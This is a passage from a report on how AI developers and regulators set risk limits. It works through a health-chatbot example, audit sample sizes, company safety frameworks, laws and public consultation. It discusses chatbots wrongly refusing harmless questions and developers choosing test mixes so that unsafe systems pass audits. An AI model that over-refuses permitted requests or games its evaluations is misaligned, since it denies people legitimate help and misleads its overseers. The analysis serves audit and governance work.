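| Exposure-weighted mean | 3.7 | 3.25 | 5.7 |
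| Exposure-weighted geometric mean | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Most risk-averse group | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

C's much stricter answer barely lowers the exposure-weighted mean, although that rule is meant to protect C. The most risk-averse rule sets the limit at C's answer of 0.1, where the chatbot would wrongly refuse 4,000 in 10,000 questions. Errors in the weights matter less here, since moving 10 percentage points of exposure from A to C lowers the weighted mean by 0.9.

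The auditor should also check whether the developer averaged people's limits or their ratios of refusals to harmful answers, because the two methods gave different results for Anna and Ben. Near a limit *L*, preventing one more harmful answer causes about 400/*L*² more refusals, which is the slope of the refusal curve. If each group's answer is the limit it would choose, A considers a harmful answer as bad as 4 refusals, B as bad as 25 and C as bad as 400. The population mean of these ratios is about 50, which corresponds to a limit of 2.8, whereas averaging the limits gives 7.3.

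The mix of test questions can also distort the result. If testers draw questions in proportion to users, only 10% come from group C, and the measured average is 1.4*x* instead of 3*x*. A chatbot that just meets a limit of 3.7 harmful answers per 10,000 on this test would give C about 13. A developer has a motive to choose such a mix. In simulations by deVadoss, letting developers choose the mix without penalty raised an unsafe system's chance of passing from 0.2% to 46%. Penalties based on the questions users actually asked removed almost all of that advantage.

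### Reporting errors by group

An audit of overall performance can easily miss a high failure rate in a small group. deVadoss considers a group that accounts for 1% of a system's use and suffers failures 15% of the time, three times the permitted 5%, while everyone else's rate is 2%. The system would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time and would almost always pass an audit of 1,600. Checking the group properly requires 312 cases from that group, or a total sample of 31,200 if auditors sample in proportion to use.

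Measuring rare errors requires even larger samples. If auditors find six harmful answers in 10,000 for group C and one in 10,000 for A and B, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 13 per 10,000 for C and from almost 0 to 5.6 for A and B. The auditors could not rule out that the chatbot errs equally often for everyone. To show with 95% confidence that C's rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 answers to C's questions with no harmful ones. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5 in 10,000 would pass that test only 22% of the time, so a fair test would need even more answers.

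*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a way to estimate performance for groups with fewer than 25 observations, but no method can reliably detect an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers from a sample of 25. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns against relying on bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, when samples are extremely small. If a sample contains no errors, every resample also contains none, so the interval includes only zero even when the true error rate is higher.

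Auditors also need to know who asked each question. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) used an AI model to rate real conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About a quarter of those that seemed low-risk in isolation became high-risk once the model considered what the user had revealed earlier, such as a chronic illness. This happened more often to users aged 36 and over than to those aged 18 to 25, a difference that was hard to see when the model rated each answer alone. An auditor who ignores context could therefore report equal error rates for groups that face different risks.

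### Improving the system for C or tightening it for everyone

Tightening the chatbot to hold C's error rate to 1 also reduces the rate for A and B to 0.2, although A would accept 10 and B would accept 4. A and B would get half of the extra refusals, for a benefit they did not ask for. Applying the strict setting only to C's questions would spare them those refusals, but the chatbot would still wrongly refuse about 1 in 15 of C's questions.

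The 667 refusals may also be an underestimate, because the calculation assumes that tightening reduces every group's errors by the same proportion. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that could decline to answer when they were unsure. On one set of sentence pairs, going from answering everything to answering half reduced the worst-served group's error rate from 35% to 25% and the next group's from 23% to 5%, so the ratio between them rose from 1.5 to 5. On a set of celebrity photos, the worst-served group's accuracy fell, because the model was often confident when it was wrong about them. If the model is also confident in its errors on group C, tightening may never bring that group's rate down to 1.

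If retraining reduced C's error rate to that of A and B without adding refusals, the developer could hold everyone to a limit of 1 with about 133 false refusals per 10,000 instead of 667. That is fewer than the 400 in the first version of the example because the unequal chatbot already worked better for A and B than the earlier chatbot did.

Such improvements are possible. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about as well in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as in more widely supported languages. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues used simulated patients to test a tool for choosing antidepressants. Its first guess at the medical term a patient meant was right 82% of the time for patients with high health literacy and 48% for those with low literacy. They suggest having the tool ask clarifying questions,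 which would help patients with low literacy without refusing anyone.

Better systems can also reduce both kinds of error for everyone. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between how often 21 models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.8% and 0.16%. The 400 in the formula therefore applies to a particular chatbot and can fall when the developer improves that chatbot.

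To judge whether a change is an improvement, an auditor should report each group's harmful answers and false refusals before and after it, not only the gap between groups. A developer could close the gap by making the chatbot worse for both A and B, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls levelling down.

In the invented case, retraining would produce about 53,000 fewer false refusals a year than tightening, and the developer can weigh that against its cost. The developer may still need a strict setting until retraining is finished. Anthropic used one with a filter against biological misuse, a different problem from bad medical advice. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the filter and cut the number it diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

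## How developers and regulators set limits now

The companies that build the most capable AI models rarely publish numerical limits on acceptable risk like those worked out for the health chatbot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the documents in which twelve of these companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons. None of the documents described asking the public how much risk is acceptable.

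The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% means it barely mentions it, and 50% means it covers it moderately well. The table gives three of the criteria.

| Company | States a risk tolerance in words | Attaches a probability to it | Consults the public or regulators about it |
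|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind scored 10% for consultation because it referred to research and to information shared in industry forums, so even that score does not reflect contact with the public.

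Even a company that adopted every rival's best practices would score only 23% on setting a risk tolerance, although its overall score would be 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The scores cover only published documents, and a company may have stricter unpublished figures. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework. Companies earn points for stating a tolerance, whether or not it is sensible, so a developer that said it would accept a one in ten chance of a million deaths would score well on the first two criteria.

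### Severity without probability

Most stated tolerances specify a harm but not its probability. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's refers to thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Britain's nuclear regulator specifies a probability as well as a number of deaths. It treats accidents that kill 100 or more people as unacceptable if their chance at one site is above 1 in 100,000 a year. If a developer specifies only the 100 deaths, outsiders can't tell whether it would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100.

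The definitions also put deaths beside money. Pairing 100 deaths with $1 billion treats one death as comparable to $10 million of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same two figures. The comparison is loose, because these numbers mark where a harm starts to count as severe and are not prices. Still, the US Department of Transportation explains at length how it arrived at $14.2 million for a statistical life, while these frameworks leave readers to calculate the ratio themselves.

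### Changes in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that approach in February 2026.

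Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It reasons that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development.

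The new policy also introduces regular reports on whether the benefits of Anthropic's models to the world justify their risks. This comparison reflects risk tolerance better than a limit on risk alone, since the risk people will accept depends on what they gain. But Anthropic estimates both the benefits and the risks, and a company that earns money from releasing models has a reason to rate the benefits highly. Anthropic aims to have independent reviewers assess the reports. They can test its reasoning, but to test its value judgement they would also need evidence of what other people would accept.

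Anthropic's argument is persuasive because a unilateral pause could leave the public facing the same danger from someone else's model. But every developer can use this argument. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also allows the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models. If five developers in turn each release a model 10% riskier than the last, the fifth model is 61% riskier than the one they started from.

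OpenAI (2026) published its new framework in May to show how it meets European and Californian law. It now estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for three of its four categories of risk, and it records in writing why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that justification. The published tiers, however, describe what a model can do and do not include a probability of harm that OpenAI would accept. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat.

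Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Users and people whom a misused model might harm have no formal role in this process.

### What the rules require

Laws and official guidance mostly let the organisation that creates a risk decide how much of it is acceptable. The table compares five sets of rules.

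| Rules | Test | Who sets the level | Duty to hear affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The remaining risk must be acceptable | The provider | None, but the provider must consider effects on under-18s and other vulnerable groups |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Measurable risk tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin | The developer, under the supervision of the European AI Office | None |
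| California's SB 53 | The developer must follow its own published framework | The developer | None |
| US NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No set level, and use is voluntary | Each organisation | None, though the framework advises organisations to identify stakeholders |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads overall | The transport secretary, who must put the principles before Parliament | The minister must consult organisations representing road users, among others |

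The EU AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and policing as high-risk. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act does not set those thresholds. Public bodies and some companies that use the systems must list the groups likely to be affected. The Act's preamble suggests, but does not require, involving representatives of those groups.

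Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the code of practice. The code requires them to justify their criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which gives regulators reasoning they can challenge. A developer could meet this requirement by arguing carefully for a level of risk that most of the public would reject.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to be vague. A breach is much harder to prove when a developer promises "appropriate" safeguards than when it promises that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them will succeed. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable limit of this kind. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, so the companies'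 early choices also shaped the rules that now apply to them.

NIST, the US standards agency, deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. That definition suits a bank deciding how much of its own money to lend, but it fits badly when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, because the patients bear most of the risk. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, NIST does ask organisations to specify the relevant stakeholders. A hospital could use that step to find out what patients would accept.

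The British law on self-driving vehicles comes closest to a public standard. Ministers must turn its two tests into a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in June 2025. If the principles don't treat groups of road users separately, they could allow roads to become safer overall but more dangerous for one group. In the earlier example, self-driving cars would cut road deaths from 1,000 a year to 800, but pedestrian deaths could rise from 250 to 300 at the same time. Regulators could prevent this by applying the "careful and competent" test to collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users as well as to the total. The minister must consult organisations that represent road users but chooses which ones, so some of these groups may not be heard.

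### The make-up and views of AI experts

If developers set the threshold, the outlook of people who work on AI matters. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect.

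These percentages imply that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the positive share would have been about 50%, closing only about a sixth of the gap between experts and the public. Even the female experts were twice as likely as the public to be positive. Hiring more women would bring in some views a company now hears less often, but would not be enough to make its decisions reflect outsiders' tolerance.

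Experts' views also differ by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People in industry may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

Many AI experts surveyed by Pew Research Center think AI design favours some people's perspectives. Three-quarters thought designers take men's views into account at least somewhat well, but only 44% thought the same of women's. Half of male experts thought designers consider women's views well, compared with 27% of female experts. For racial groups, the figures were 73% for white adults' views, 50% for Asian adults', 27% for Black adults' and 25% for Hispanic adults'. Pew could not report Black and Hispanic experts' answers separately because too few responded.

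The survey shows that many people close to the work doubt that designers hear everyone equally. These are impressions, and they do not show that any particular limit reflects white men's tolerance. The respondents were conference authors and speakers, few of whom decide when to release a model.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 4,260 researchers in 92 countries, 81% of them men. The researchers were asked in mid-2024 to pick AI's negative effects from a list, and their top three matched the British public's: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When asked for their greatest worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, which is prominent in companies' frameworks.

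The researchers and the public differed far more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. The comparison is rough because the public survey was a year older and covered only Britain, and fewer than one in ten invited researchers took part.

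People who agree about harms can still set very different limits. In the earlier example of a medical chatbot, someone neutral about risk would accept an error rate of up to 4.8%. Someone who agrees about the harm of a wrong answer but values a right answer only a fifth as much as the first person does would accept at most 1%. A developer that asks the public only about dangers would miss this difference, and might conclude from shared worries that everyone would accept its limit.

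Among the researchers, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their greatest worry (8% against 4%), and they agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. But almost all researchers supported that idea to some degree, and two-thirds thought the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Few researchers would probably object in principle to a company seeking the views of affected people.

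### Ways to consult the public

A representative panel is the simplest remedy. It can answer the same questions every year and is large enough to measure the average answer, but its members may know little about the system. In a citizens' assembly, a smaller group chosen largely by lot hears evidence and deliberates over several days. An assembly suits questions where people's first answers rest on factual mistakes.

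Random selection can leave out the people most at risk. If a group makes up 3% of the population, a random assembly of 50 has a 22% chance of including none of its members and a 56% chance of including at most one. Organisers therefore need to recruit such people deliberately or hold separate sessions with them. Britain's Citizens' Biometrics Council, which the Ada Lovelace Institute convened in 2020, had 50 members and also held separate workshops with disabled people, ethnic minorities and LGBT people.

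Multistakeholder panels bring together companies, researchers and campaign groups. Their members know more than randomly selected people would, but they speak for organisations, and companies can afford to send more people to more meetings. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the EU's code of practice, but AI developers also had their own workshops with the experts who drafted it. The participants helped decide what companies must justify, but the companies still choose the acceptable level of risk.

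Two AI developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The organisers grouped participants by how they voted, then scored each principle by multiplying the levels of support in each group, which protects a minority without giving it a veto. Suppose 95% of one group and 20% of the other back the first principle, and 60% of both back the second. The scores are 0.19 and 0.36, so the second principle ranks higher, even if the first group is four times as large, which would give the first principle 80% support overall.

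A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their rankings largely agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others. People outside the company influenced the text, but OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which disagreements to act on.

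Neither exercise set an error limit, which would have required participants to choose between settings with different numbers of missed harms and false alarms.

Critics have long complained that public participation can be cosmetic. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of citizen participation on which consultation counts as tokenism unless people have some assurance that their views will be used. A company can reasonably reply that a panel of volunteers has no mandate to run its product and that some of the panel's requests may be unsafe or illegal. As a safeguard, the company can still publish its intended limit before it consults anyone and say which answers would change it. If no answer would, the consultation is cosmetic, however well the company runs it. If the panel asks for a stricter limit and the company keeps its own, readers can see that and judge the reasons.

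### Legal limits on separate thresholds

A developer that finds that risk tolerance differs by sex or race usually cannot give each group its own cut-off. US law forbids employers to use different cut-off scores in job tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums, even when statistics show different risks. In Britain, treating someone worse because of their sex or race is generally unlawful, whatever the motive.

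A single cut-off can also be unlawful. Under British law, a rule that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A developer whose filter blocked one ethnic group's harmless messages far more often than other people's would have to justify the filter on those grounds, and would struggle to do so if retraining could have fixed the fault.

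For disability, however, Britain's Equality Act allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably than others. Many people in the health chatbot's group C, who have a long-term illness, would count as disabled. But it is unclear whether a strict setting would be more favourable treatment, because in the earlier example it reduced the harmful answers they received but wrongly refused about 1 in 15 of their questions. Letting every user choose whether to use the strict setting would avoid most of this problem.

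A developer that applies one cut-off to everyone can still compare errors by sex and race, and the law sometimes requires such checks. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to check whether its live facial recognition software was biased. European law gives data on ethnicity extra protection, but the AI Act permits its use, under conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

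### Documenting the choice

A developer that has done this work should publish enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. The table shows what such a record might contain for the health chatbot. The survey details are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The limit and what it covers | 3.7 harmful answers per 10,000, averaged over all questions |
| Definition of an error | An answer that at least two of three doctors think likely to injure the user |
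| Whose tolerance the developer measured | 1,200 current users in three groups, surveyed in English |
| What they chose between | Complete settings, each with its harmful answers and false refusals |
| Rule and weights | Mean weighted by share of questions: A 20%, B 30%, C 50% |
| Limits under other rules | Population mean 7.3, most risk-averse group 1 |
| Results by group | 1.2 harmful answers per 10,000 for A and B, 6.2 for C |
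| Who was left out | Under-18s, former users, people who do not read English |
| Who decided, and any advice they rejected | The head of safety, after a patient panel had asked for a limit of 2 |
| When to review it | After retraining, or if C's share of questions passes 60% |

A reader would see from the row on results by group that group C faces six times the error rate it said it would accept. The row on people left out needs the most thought, because a developer can easily list the groups it tried and failed to recruit but may miss those it never thought to recruit. Reading complaints and talking to organisations that represent patients can help the developer find them.

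The record should also include old versions and the reasons for each change. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards. Anthropic's change in 2026 was at least as large, but the company published its reasoning, which critics could then dispute.

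If only one company publishes such a record, it takes a risk, because precise figures are easier to enforce and attack than vague ones. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same record from every developer, without having to choose a risk tolerance themselves.
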